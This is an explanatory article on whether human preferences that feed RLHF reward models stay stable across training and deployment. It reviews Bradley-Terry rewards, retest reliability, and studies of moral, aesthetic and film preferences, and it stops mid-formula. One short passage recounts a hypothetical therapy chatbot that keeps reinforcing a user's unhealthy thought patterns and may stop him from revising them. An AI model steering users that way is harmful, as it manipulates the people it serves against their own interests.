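# How long human preferences stay stable, compared with how long AI systems are trained and used

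## What it means to assume that preferences stay the same

AI systems such as chatbots and image generators learn partly from human judgements. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and train the system to produce more of what people chose. These judgements come from particular people in particular weeks, but the finished system is used for months or years, often by people who never judged anything. This approach makes sense only if the preferences behind the training data are the same as its later users' preferences. This condition is called the stationarity assumption, because statisticians call a process stationary when its behaviour does not depend on the date.

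*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) identifies stable preferences as a key assumption of current methods for training on preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption unrealistic. Without a time limit, it is plainly false, because people tire of songs, change their minds about policies and sometimes revise what they want from life. But it can still be a good approximation for a year or two. How good depends on how fast preferences change and how long developers spend collecting judgements, training a model and keeping it in service.

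### Learning from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model, a program that generates text, until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human comparisons of outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an output. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this last step.

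Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. For tone or politeness, there is also no single correct reply to write. Automatic checks can replace human judges in mathematics and programming, but they cannot score tone, so developers still need people, or an AI judge that stands in for them, to do that.

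The reward model gives each reply a single number, its reward r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

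Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better. Reply A is one plain sentence and reply B is a long plan with headings. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.4, the difference is 1.1, and the formula gives A about a 75% chance of being preferred. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability because the formula uses only the difference, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other replies.

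Training infers the rewards from the choices. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With the numbers above, a person who picks A adds 0.29 and a person who picks B adds 1.39. If 75 people out of 100 pick A, the total penalty is lowest when the difference in reward is the logarithm of 75/25, which is again about 1.1. In practice, training fits the reward model to a whole dataset of pairs at once, and the model then has to score replies that nobody has compared.

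Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same formula, so any assumption the formula makes about time also applies to this method.

### A reward without a date

The reward is r(x, y), where x is the user's prompt and y is the reply, so it doesn't depend on the date. A choice between the same two replies to a prompt has the same probabilities in March as in November. Son and colleagues compare this with a reward that includes time, r(x, y, t), in which the same reply to the same prompt can earn a different reward at a different time t.

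Researchers were leaving out the time variable, t, before chatbots existed. Reinforcement learning was developed on games and control problems, where a given action in a given situation always returns the same reward. A win at backgammon, for example, is worth as much this year as last. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how RLHF inherited the assumption that rewards are stable, and objects that human preferences constantly drift. Logic and rational choice theory also traditionally treated preferences as fixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic*.

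Specialists need not take the formula literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a deliberately minimal, local approximation that is good for the sort of comparisons people actually made. It seems natural to apply "local" to time as well, so that the approximation is good near the dates of the data and less certain further from them.

The assumption is that all the judgements in the dataset come from a single r, and that this r still holds when people use the model. Either part can be false while the other is true.

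Suppose a developer collects judgements for a year. For the first six months, 75% of people prefer A to B, then the share falls to 25% and stays there. Over the whole year A wins half the comparisons, so the fitted difference in reward is zero, which would mean that people were indifferent, though they never were. The preferences at the end of the year still hold at release, but the training did not separate them from the earlier ones. Son and colleagues describe how, in general, a real change of preference within a dataset looks like noise in the labels.

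A developer might collect all its preference data in one week, from people who agree with one another, and release a model that people still use three years later. The dataset would be perfectly consistent, but checking it could not reveal whether preferences had changed since that week, because it contains no later data.

Son and colleagues propose giving older comparisons less weight. If the weight falls by a tenth with each time step, a comparison ten steps older than the newest one counts for about a third as much. This helps with the flip in the middle of the year but does nothing for the three years after release. They acknowledge that their model stays static once it is released, so future users get a system fitted to past preferences. Their tests also used artificial drift, created for example by switching from one automatic judge to another partway through the data. The results are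 therefore good evidence of how drift would affect training, but not of how much real people's preferences drift.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong later. A developer learns a reward model from a man named Charlie, who at the time endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and then trains a therapy chatbot to score well on it over long conversations. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them. (It may also be part of the reason he never does, which is a separate problem.)

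### Tastes, attitudes and values

"Preference" covers several things that may well last for different lengths of time. A taste is a liking for particular things, such as a song, an image or a style of reply. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of an issue, group or policy. A value is a general aim that guides a person across situations, such as security or freedom. In reinforcement learning, however, a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert notes that papers on RLHF use both senses and don't always make clear which is meant.

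A single comparison can reflect tastes, opinions and values. Someone might pick one of two replies about rent control because its sentences are shorter, because it opposes rent control, or because it puts tenants' security ahead of owners' freedom. The developer sees only which reply was chosen, and the reward model combines these possible reasons into a single score, r. If tastes fade faster than values, parts of the same r go out of date at different speeds.

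The main ingredient of a preference depends on the task. Lambert describes preference training for chatbots as largely a matter of style, which would make the preferences involved mostly taste. By contrast, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied moral preferences by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They point out that the usual way to build such preferences into an AI system is to ask people once.

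### One person or an average

The kidney study also gives an example of r for one person. Keswani and colleagues described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children and the years on the waiting list, and gave each participant their own set of weights on those features. A patient's score is the weighted sum of these features, and the difference between two patients' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. If a participant's preferences changed, the change would appear in their weights, provided their answers were reliable enough to show it.

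Chatbot developers mostly pool comparisons from many paid workers and fit one r to all of them. As Liu and colleagues observe, the basic formula implicitly assumes that everyone who gives a label shares the same preferences. When people differ, the pooled r is a kind of average, but it can favour a different option from the average of their individual rewards. Suppose two people mildly prefer A, each with a reward difference of 1.5, and a third strongly prefers B, with a difference of 4. If all three use the same scale, the average difference favours B. But the first two each pick A about 82% of the time and the third picks it about 2% of the time, so A wins 55% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher reward.

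*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) states the general result that a model trained on pooled data does not necessarily rank outputs by their average value to the group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says a reward learned from such data can act like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people against one another that nobody openly chose.

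An average preference can stay the same while the preferences of individual people change. If ten people switch from A to B while ten others switch from B to A, all twenty have changed their minds but the average is the same. A developer with one pooled reward model would not need to update it, while a developer with a personal model for each person would need to update all twenty.

### What counts as a change

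Someone who wants coffee every morning and wine every night has not changed preferences between breakfast and dinner. The reward depends on the situation x as well as on the drink, so a single fixed r can score coffee higher in the morning and wine higher at night. In practice, though, if nobody recorded the time of day, the person's choices look inconsistent, and if all the data came from mornings, the first choice of wine looks like a change in preferences.

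One could even protect the stationarity assumption from any objection by including the calendar date in x. People's preferences in 2026 and 2029 would then belong to different situations under a single, unchanging r. This is mathematically valid but useless in practice, because no one in 2026 can supply comparisons for 2029. It only makes sense to treat something as context if the situation can recur. Carroll and colleagues add that including a person's changing state of mind in the description of the situation still leaves open which state the system should serve.

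It is harder to say whether a preference has changed when a person learns something new. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models, one person asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the person preferred that reply. Zuma left office in February 2018. Someone who had missed the news might have picked the Zuma answer, then picked the Ramaphosa answer after reading a newspaper, even though they wanted a true answer both times.

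Standard rational choice theory, as described in *A model of non-informational preference change*, assumes that a person's fundamental preferences stay fixed and that their preferences among the available options change only when they learn something. The same paper argues that this leaves out changes that come from experience or psychological shifts. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) proposes that such changes happen because preferences depend on which properties of the options matter to a person, and new properties can start to matter. For example, a new parent who has known the crash ratings of cars for years may begin to care about how safe a car is. The parent's fundamental preferences have then changed without any new information.

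A reward model cannot distinguish a change in what people believe from a change in what they want, because it scores replies and has no separate record of either. Both changes make its r for the Zuma answer out of date, but they require different fixes. When beliefs about the world change, a developer needs to update the facts, and can do so without asking anyone what they want.

A user base's preferences can also change because its members change. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users prefer short replies. Over a year, half of the users, chosen at random, are replaced by newcomers, of whom only 40% prefer short replies. The share among all users drops to 55%, and the reward difference that fits the group falls from about 0.85 to 0.20. The assumption has then failed for a pooled reward model even though no individual's preferences changed, while a personal model of anyone who stayed is as accurate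 as before. The preferences of judges and users can also differ from the first day. Professional workforces produce much of the data for the best-known chatbots, and Lambert lists as an open question whether their preferences carry over to the people who use the product.

Son and colleagues group together new information, a different mix of people answering, and social influence or cultural trends as causes of preference drift. By the stricter standard, new information changes beliefs, a different mix of people is turnover, and only social influence and culture clearly change what a given person wants. Grouping them is reasonable for a developer who only needs the reward model to be right, but the resulting drift does not measure how fickle people are.

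It is also hard to tell in real cases whether a person's preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may just be hungry tonight and be glad of the rule tomorrow. She may have had reassuring test results. Or she may have stopped caring about her health. Her request is the same in all three cases, but only in the last has her preference changed.

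The stationarity assumption requires the preferences behind a judgement to last until a system acts on that judgement, not for a person's whole life. That period begins before the model is trained. A claim that preferences are fixed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how long they stay fixed and from what point that time is measured.

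## Telling a changed preference from an unreliable answer

People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time even when their preferences haven't changed, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Counting how many answers differ therefore doesn't by itself show how long preferences last. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of choosing the one-sentence reply about sleep over the long plan. If she judges the same pair twice, two weeks apart, and each answer is a fresh draw at 75%, her answers will differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time, even though her r is the same in both weeks.

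*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, includes a small direct test with chatbot replies. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of pairs. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Fixed preferences can produce agreement this low. If everyone had an 80% chance of choosing one particular reply in each pair, both times, their two answers would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Real probabilities vary from pair to pair, so this calculation shows only that 68% agreement doesn't require any change in preferences. With ten people, the test is also too small to rule out change.

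Some answers don't reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM conversations for identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

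They sorted 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and four as confusion about the task. Only one seemed to be a genuine preference that had yet to settle. These proportions depend heavily on the sorting rule, which treats a shifting score as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so greetings fall into that category almost by definition.

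### Correlations, ranks and averages

Psychologists usually measure stability with a retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question at two times. It is 1 when the first answers predict the second perfectly along a rising straight line, and 0 when they don't help to predict them that way at all. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's answers that is not random error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, writes it as a ratio:

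$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

V is variance, a measure of spread. The first term is the spread of people's real positions, and the second is the spread that random error adds. If nobody changes between the two occasions and the errors are independent, the retest correlation equals the reliability. A retest correlation of 0.6 can therefore occur even when nobody's real position has changed.

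Reliability also depends on how much people differ from one another. If the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.8 in a varied group with a true variance of 4, but only 0.2 in a like-minded group with a true variance of 0.25, even though people in both groups answer equally precisely. Krajcsi points out that a test can be less reliable among university students than among everyone of their age, because the students are more alike. In the extreme case, 99% of judges prefer a correct answer to a wrong one on both occasions, and the exceptions are random slips. The retest correlation is then about zero, even though the preference is very stable.

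A correlation also misses any change that everyone shares. Suppose four people rate long and short chatbot replies out of 10 in January and again in December, and all four give short replies a 5 both times.

| Person | Long replies, January | Long replies, December | Choice in January | Choice in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | Short | Short |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | Short | Long |
| Chloe | 6 | 8 | Long | Long |
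| Dev | 8 | 10 | Long | Long |

The average rating of long replies rises from 5 to 7. This shift in the whole group's average answer is called a mean-level change. Rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another, is perfect. Ana is still at the bottom and Dev is still at the top, and the retest correlation is 1. But the share of people who choose long replies has risen from 50% to 75%, and a reward model from January would score long replies too low.

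In real data, a group's average score and the ranking of people within it can both change. In *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, agreeableness had a retest correlation of 0.50 over six years, and its average rose by 0.72 standard deviations. Openness had a retest correlation of 0.62, but its average barely changed.

A comparison between two replies depends on how one person ranks the options. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, calls the stability of that ranking ipsative stability. It concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence, while rank-order stability concerns whether he always values tradition more than Jane does. Ben's own ranking changed, but his place among the four did not. According to *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders*, researchers in that field have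 mostly studied rank-order and mean-level stability. Where the same is true of research on preferences, the published figures are only indirect evidence about r.

### Who should get the kidney?

Before the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked the same people about pairs of hypothetical patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared every time. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and reordered their features to make it harder for participants to recognise a pair and repeat a remembered answer. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

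When uncontroversial pairs were repeated, participants departed from their own more frequent choice 1% of the time or less. For controversial pairs, the paper's abstract gives a rate of around 10 to 18%, but its results for the individual pairs that met its definition of controversial range from about 10 to 14%. Only one pair in the first study met that definition. In the second study, only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on every repeated pair.

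The 14% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because this measure cannot exceed 50%. Someone who tossed a fair coin on 20 occasions would, on average, depart from their more frequent choice about 41% of the time, so 14% is roughly a third of the way from perfect consistency to guessing. The figure also understates how often two sessions would disagree, because someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time gives different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions.

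Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. In the second study, a pop-up let participants change each choice, but they did so in under 2% of trials on the repeated pairs. Unusual answers also took longer than usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one controversial pair. The amount of information wasn't decisive either, because people gave their usual answer 99% of the time on one uncontroversial pair that, like the controversial pairs, differed on all five features.

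The best predictor of instability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues scored the patients with each participant's own feature weights, as the later study did, and choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (on controversial pairs, the score gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43). A fixed reward with random error would produce this pattern, because the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing either option approaches 50% as their rewards get closer. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs, which might have exaggerated the link, but Keswani and colleagues found the same link when they estimated the weights only from other pairs.

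### Noise, indecision or change

A close decision can also leave someone unwilling to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 choices between patients who needed a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could ask for a coin flip instead, and did so in 30% of their answers. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have asked for a coin flip leaned about 70 to 30 towards the more popular patient when they had to choose. If the patients had seemed equal to them, they should have split evenly, and the less popular patient would have received about 23% of the forced group's votes instead of the actual 17%.

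Their answers therefore still contained information about their preferences. McElfresh and colleagues list reasons for indecision other than a tie, such as each patient being better in some respect, or a person not wanting to "play god". Someone who would rather leave the matter to chance, but has to choose, may well pick a different patient each week without changing their view.

It is harder to show that people really changed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of possible pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people. Some disagreement is expected even if a person hasn't changed, because 60 choices don't determine a model precisely. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the models from different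 sessions agreed only about 88% of the time. They treat the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that real people changed how they decide. This evidence is weak, because a person who followed a fixed rule but made ordinary random errors would also score below 88%.

Keswani and colleagues ran a better test on 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The models of a person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12. Random error alone would not grow with the time between sessions, so this suggests some real change, though not much.

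The 147 people whose answers and models were steadiest relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, perhaps because they were getting tired or finding out what they cared about. Another 153 people had unsteady answers and models, and the measured shift in their weights grew from session to session. That growth proves little, because the measure adds up the changes between sessions and so can only rise. But in three of four tests, models trained on one session from this group made more errors the further ahead they had to predict.

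Another way to tell whether a preference has really changed is to check whether the change lasts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one person must die to save five. After about a week, the retest correlation was 0.66, and 14% of ratings had crossed from one side of the scale to the other. In a third round a week later, the odds of a shift were about three times as high for people who had already shifted on that dilemma, whereas most should have kept their new answers if they had thought the matter over and changed their minds. People who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about 17% of the shifts.

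Most of the instability in these studies therefore seems to come from people wavering over hard cases. But two or three weeks is a short time for a moral view to change, so the studies are better evidence of how noisy people's answers are than of how quickly their views change.

### Separating error from change

Two rounds of questions can't separate error from change, but three can, because real change accumulates while random error doesn't. Replication Index, the blog of the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, explains a method that Heise published in 1969. Let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the true correlations between neighbouring rounds, and let rel be the reliability, which the method assumes is the same in each round. The observed correlations are then:

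$$r_{12} = rel \times s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = rel \times s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = rel \times s_{12} \times s_{23}$$

When the same people answer a survey three times, the reliability of their answers is the product of the correlations between successive rounds, divided by the correlation between the first and last rounds: rel = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. In a long-running American survey, the correlations for neuroticism were 0.78 and 0.80 over successive ten-year gaps and 0.72 over the full 20 years. With no measurement error, the 20-year correlation should have been 0.78 × 0.80, or 0.62. The higher observed value implies a reliability of 0.87, so the true 20-year correlation is 0.72 / 0.87, or 0.83.

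Heise's method assumes that correlations eventually fall to zero. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, proposed a model in which part of what distinguishes people never changes. Their Meta-Analytic Stability and Change model gives the retest correlation after t years as:

$$r(t) = rel \times \left(change \times (stabch^{t} - 1) + 1\right)$$

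Here, rel is again reliability, and change is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from factors that can change. The remaining share, 1 − change, is permanent. The stability of the changing part, stabch, is its correlation with itself one year later. When t is zero, stabch^t is 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the retest correlation is rel. As t grows, stabch^t shrinks towards zero and the retest correlation levels off at rel × (1 − change).

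With illustrative values of 0.6 for rel, 0.3 for change and 0.9 for stabch, the bracket after one year is 0.3 × (0.9 − 1) + 1 = 0.97. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.58.

| Time between answers | Retest correlation | Correlation without random error |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| One year | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Two years | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Ten years | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.42 | 0.70 |

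A developer could mistake unreliable answers for a large change in preferences. If users' answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.58, but retesting the same users immediately would have given 0.60, change accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.42 shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1. A drop that small would also be hard to detect. If the developer retested one group immediately and a different group after a year, each group would need more than 8,000 people for the drop to be twice its standard error.

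In the data that Anusic and Schimmack combined, the changing share was 17% for personality traits and between 42% and 56% for life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect (moods and feelings). Measures of affect were also less reliable, which they attribute to passing influences such as mood. A bad mood that lasts an afternoon is real, but in answers collected a year apart it looks the same as random error and lowers the estimated reliability. Treating it as error makes sense for a developer whose system will act on a judgement months later, when the mood will have passed.

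The model describes rank-order stability, so it would miss the shared rise in the four people's ratings of long replies. It may also overstate how much is permanent. Replication Index notes that the model's curve for the oldest age group flattens so early that correlations over ten and 20 years should be equal, whereas in the American survey most of them kept falling. This possible overstatement matters less over the first year or two.

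### Why choices are less reliable than self-descriptions

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest application of the model to a preference. It covers 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people reported how willing they were to take risks. For others, they reported how often they did risky things, such as drinking alcohol. There were also behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon.

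| Type of measure | Mean reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 |

The middle average covers a wide range, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. The behavioural tasks were more consistently poor, and the best, on investment, reached only 0.33. They did badly even though most combined several choices, while most self-reports were a single question.

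The low figure doesn't mean people's appetite for risk changes quickly. The estimates of real change were similar across the three types, and the correlations for behavioural tasks fell less over time because they were low from the start. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task can override people's tendencies, and that skill with numbers may affect the results. People describing how cautious they are can also draw on years of memories, while a task records only a few minutes of behaviour.

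Comparing two chatbot replies is more like a behavioural task than a self-description, because the person picks from concrete options in a fixed format. If such choices were as unreliable as the risk tasks, three quarters of the apparent differences between users would be error. A developer who trained a personal reward model for each user would then have many models that differed by chance, and refitting them later would produce apparent changes in users whose preferences had stayed the same.

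The figure is less worrying for a pooled model, since random errors largely cancel across many people. Errors biased in one direction don't cancel, however. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a bias in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Part of the gap could come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

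More data from each person also helps. If the errors are independent, averaging n measurements, each with reliability rel, gives a reliability of:

$$\frac{n \times rel}{1 + (n - 1) \times rel}$$

Combining four measurements raises a reliability of 0.25 to 0.57, and combining nine raises it to 0.75. However, choices from one sitting share the same mood and tiredness, so their errors aren't fully independent. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* found that reliability rose with the number of trials, but that stable results may require more than one session. Combining different measures can also help. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* describes a general risk score, drawn from 39 measures, with a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months.

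Self-descriptions of risk were much more reliable than choices, but the two may not measure the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. Random error can't fully explain this, because two measures of exactly the same thing with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would have a correlation of about 0.39, the square root of the product of those reliabilities. A developer who replaced comparisons with a questionnaire about what users like might therefore get steadier answers about something other than what people choose.

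## How long tastes last

People's preferences among pictures seem to shift even over two weeks. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank four sets of eight images from least to most favourite. The sets were landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits and photographs of the same sitters. Two weeks later the participants ranked each set again, which they had not known they would be asked to do. Even in the age group whose rankings changed least, images moved by about one rank on average.

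### Ranking the same pictures twice

Pugach and colleagues counted how many places each image moved between rankings and averaged this over the eight images in a set. An identical ranking gives 0. A completely reversed ranking gives 4, because the images move by 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 places, for a total of 32 and an average of 4. *An Island of Stability*, an earlier study with the same images, gives this example. Pugach and colleagues subtracted the average from 4, so a higher score means a more stable ranking.

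Someone who ranked the images at random both times would score about 1.37 on average, based on a simulation of 100,000 pairs of random rankings. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 1.37 to 4. The last column of the table shows how far along that range each group scored.

| Age group | People | Stability score | Distance from chance to a perfect repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 1.94 | 22% |
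| 7 to 9 | 9 | 2.80 | 54% |
| 11 to 16 | 11 | 2.68 | 50% |
| 20 to 22 | 16 | 2.93 | 59% |
| 30 and over (average 41) | 12 | 2.79 | 54% |
| Older adults (average 74) | 15 | 2.31 | 36% |

The scores form an inverted U across age, with the least stable rankings among the youngest and oldest people. Pugach and colleagues suggest that adults are better at holding on to a rule about what they like because the ability to control one's own thinking peaks in early adulthood. But the groups are very small, and the four in the middle did not differ in the statistical tests. The oldest group also lived in Austria, while everyone else lived in the United States. The curve therefore rests mainly on low scores among small children and people in their seventies. Paid judges of AI outputs are mostly working-age adults, so the lack of differences among the middle groups is more relevant to them.

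Two of the study's results are hard to reconcile. Across all ages, the average score was 2.56, meaning images moved 1.44 places on average. With eight images, that much movement would usually correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.6 between the two sessions, but the paper reports an average of 0.27. Both results could be right if a few images often moved from one end of the ranking to the other while the rest kept their places, but that pattern seems unlikely to be general. The movement score is probably more reliable, because a correlation of about 0.6 is closer to what other researchers have found.

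Memory doesn't seem to explain how stable the rankings were. Pugach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with Alzheimer's disease ranked many kinds of picture about as consistently as healthy people their age, despite remembering the pictures much less well. Photographs of faces were an exception.

People were less consistent across similar pictures on the same day than about the same pictures two weeks apart. In the first session, the score for how well each person's ranking of the paintings matched their ranking of photographs of the same subjects was 1.99 for landscapes and 1.57 for portraits, which is barely above chance. Knowing whose painted portrait someone liked best barely helped predict whose photograph they would like best. A reward model also has to apply judgements to things that nobody compared, and it can make mistakes in doing so even before preferences have had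 time to change.

### From one week to two years

The few earlier retests that Pugach and colleagues review found steadier tastes. Hönekopp (2006) had university students rate the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, and found a retest correlation of 0.74. McManus and colleagues (2010) tested nine adults' liking for geometric shapes about five months apart and found average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. McManus (1980) found fairly consistent preferences among rectangles over about two years, but tested only four people.

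Pugach and colleagues conclude that the reliability of such judgements falls rapidly within days, but the earlier figures fit better with noisy answers about tastes that change slowly. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was already there after one week, and the following months lowered the correlation by only another 0.04 to 0.14.

A rough estimate of how slowly tastes change assumes that judgements of faces and shapes are equally reliable, that nobody's taste changed in the first week, and that the true correlation then fell by the same proportion every month. After five months, the correlation would be between 0.6/0.74 and 0.7/0.74, or 0.81 to 0.95. At that rate, it would reach 0.5 in 16 months to five years, or later if part of taste is permanent. The estimate mixes students' opinions of faces with nine adults' opinions of shapes, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful.

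Some published correlations are much higher than these but measure something else. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, had people rate the beauty of 24 images twice in one session and found a retest correlation of 0.93. But the correlation compares each person's average rating across all the images. Someone who swapped their ratings of a photograph of tacos and one of a coral reef would have the same average both times. The high correlation therefore shows that people who gave higher ratings overall the first time tended to do so again, but not whether they liked the same pictures.

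Another reason Hönekopp asked people to rate faces twice was to separate private taste from slips. If someone rates a face far above the group's average, one rating can't show which it is, but a second can, because most slips aren't repeated. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, describe his finding that private taste can matter as much as shared taste, even when a standard measure of agreement between raters is as high as 0.95. A pooled reward model depends on shared taste lasting, and a personal one also depends on private taste lasting. A one-week gap is too short to show whether either lasts longer than the other.

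Some musical tastes may last for decades, though the evidence is weak. In *Listening Niches across a Century of Popular Music*, Krumhansl (2017) surveyed people born between 1940 and 1999 about songs from ten decades. They tended to prefer the music of their late adolescence and early adulthood, and this tendency was stronger among older participants. If people replaced their musical tastes every few years, a woman of 70 would have no special liking for the songs of her twenties. But Krumhansl asked each person only once, and the same woman may have ignored those songs for 30 years and come back to them out of nostalgia.

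### Going off something for a while

Someone who plays a new song 30 times in two weeks may be sick of it by the end and enjoy it again in the spring. This is satiation, a drop in liking that comes from repetition and reverses after a break, whereas a lasting change of taste remains after the break. To tell them apart, a researcher needs ratings from the start and end of the two weeks, and a third after some weeks without the song. If the ratings are reliable enough, 9, 5 and 9 suggest satiation, while 9, 5 and 5 suggest that the person's taste has changed.

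Pugach and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues (2010) that comes close to this design. Repeated exposure made young adults prefer familiar faces but new natural scenes. A week later, their preferences looked much as they had at the start. The shift away from familiar scenes resembles satiation. The pictures had no personal importance, though, and liking for a favourite song might take longer to recover.

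Some engineers now include satiation in their models. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) starts with a model of people who use a recommender system, software that picks items such as videos or songs for each user. In this model, good recommendations make people come back more often. If every recommendation were good enough, their visits would become more frequent without limit, which is absurd, so the paper adds a level of interest that runs down with extended use. This assumption is reasonable, but we can't learn from it how fast real people's interest runs down.

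Satiation is compatible with a fixed reward if the situation x includes the number of recent plays, just as it can include the time of day. But if a developer collects people's judgements only while they are tired of something, it may train a system to avoid things they would soon like again. The same could happen with a chatbot's habits, such as starting every reply with praise.

### Film ratings over many years

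Film websites have much longer records of people's tastes than laboratory studies do. *Streaming Recommender Systems* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used 100,000 ratings that 706 people gave on MovieLens, a film-rating site, between 1996 and 2015. It models each person's taste as a list of numbers that drifts at random. Chang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the speed of drift from the earlier half of the data and calculated a "half-time" of 3.12 years for users' tastes, compared with 13.06 years for the films' own characteristics.

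It is tempting to read this as the time in which half of a person's taste changes, but the formula behind it measures something different:

$$\text{correlation}^2 = \frac{C}{C + d \times \delta \times \sigma^2}$$

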